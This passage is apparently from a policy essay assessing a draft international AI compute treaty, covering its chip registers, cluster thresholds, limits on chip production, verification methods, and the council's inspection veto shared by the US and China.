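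The draft sets its threshold at 16 H100e partly because so few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 8-bit operations and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. But nine such sets working together without losses could reach 10^24 in 81 days. The draft forbids this by treating chips that share a job as one cluster, wherever they are. The ban would be hard to enforce because none of the nine sets would be on the register, and the draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" by countries to track sales of such sets.

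Secret production is probably the smallest of these gaps for now. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines those plants need. The draft would stop production at any plant that inspectors can't monitor and would let the US and China jointly cap annual output. It is weaker on parts made earlier, because the register lists chips. A stockpile of loose dies and memory like Huawei's could go unregistered and be made into finished chips after the opening count.

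Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors caught every new chip, the search for hidden chips would have to succeed only once, at the start. This is a good reason to record serial numbers and sales now, even without a treaty, because each year of unrecorded sales makes the initial count of existing chips harder.

### Would governments accept it?

Much of the verification technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how chips are used, including security features in the chips, devices attached to them and interviews with staff. They think the technical ones need much more research before they could stop someone determined to get around them. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal, carefully chosen team. Wasil and colleagues call for exercises in which experts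 try to defeat a proposed system. The main attraction of a register with physical counts is that it needs less new technology than any of these methods.

Some countries might refuse to join, but MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could still detect and deter a project outside the agreement. This seems right for a country that has to import its chips. The coalition wouldn't work without China, which can make its own, so the draft makes the United States and China the first two members of its governing council.

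That choice would let either government veto an inspection on its own soil. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council had agreed unanimously. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, an inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on each side's intelligence agencies to make up for vetoed inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. But I expect both governments would sometimes use the veto for ordinary reasons of secrecy, which would make it a poor signal.

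The register itself would be sensitive because it would give each side the locations of the other's most important data centers. Scher and colleagues list easier disabling as an advantage of consolidating chips. Baker replies that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. He concedes that governments have cared much less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, so they may accept less intrusion.

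Counting chips exposes less sensitive information than checking what they do, because an inspector can read serial numbers without seeing any code. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make checks on use credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Military and intelligence sites would remain the hardest case. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to these sites and relies more on automated monitoring. This may be the only way to get governments to sign, but it would also make these sites an obvious place for a government to hide a secret training run.
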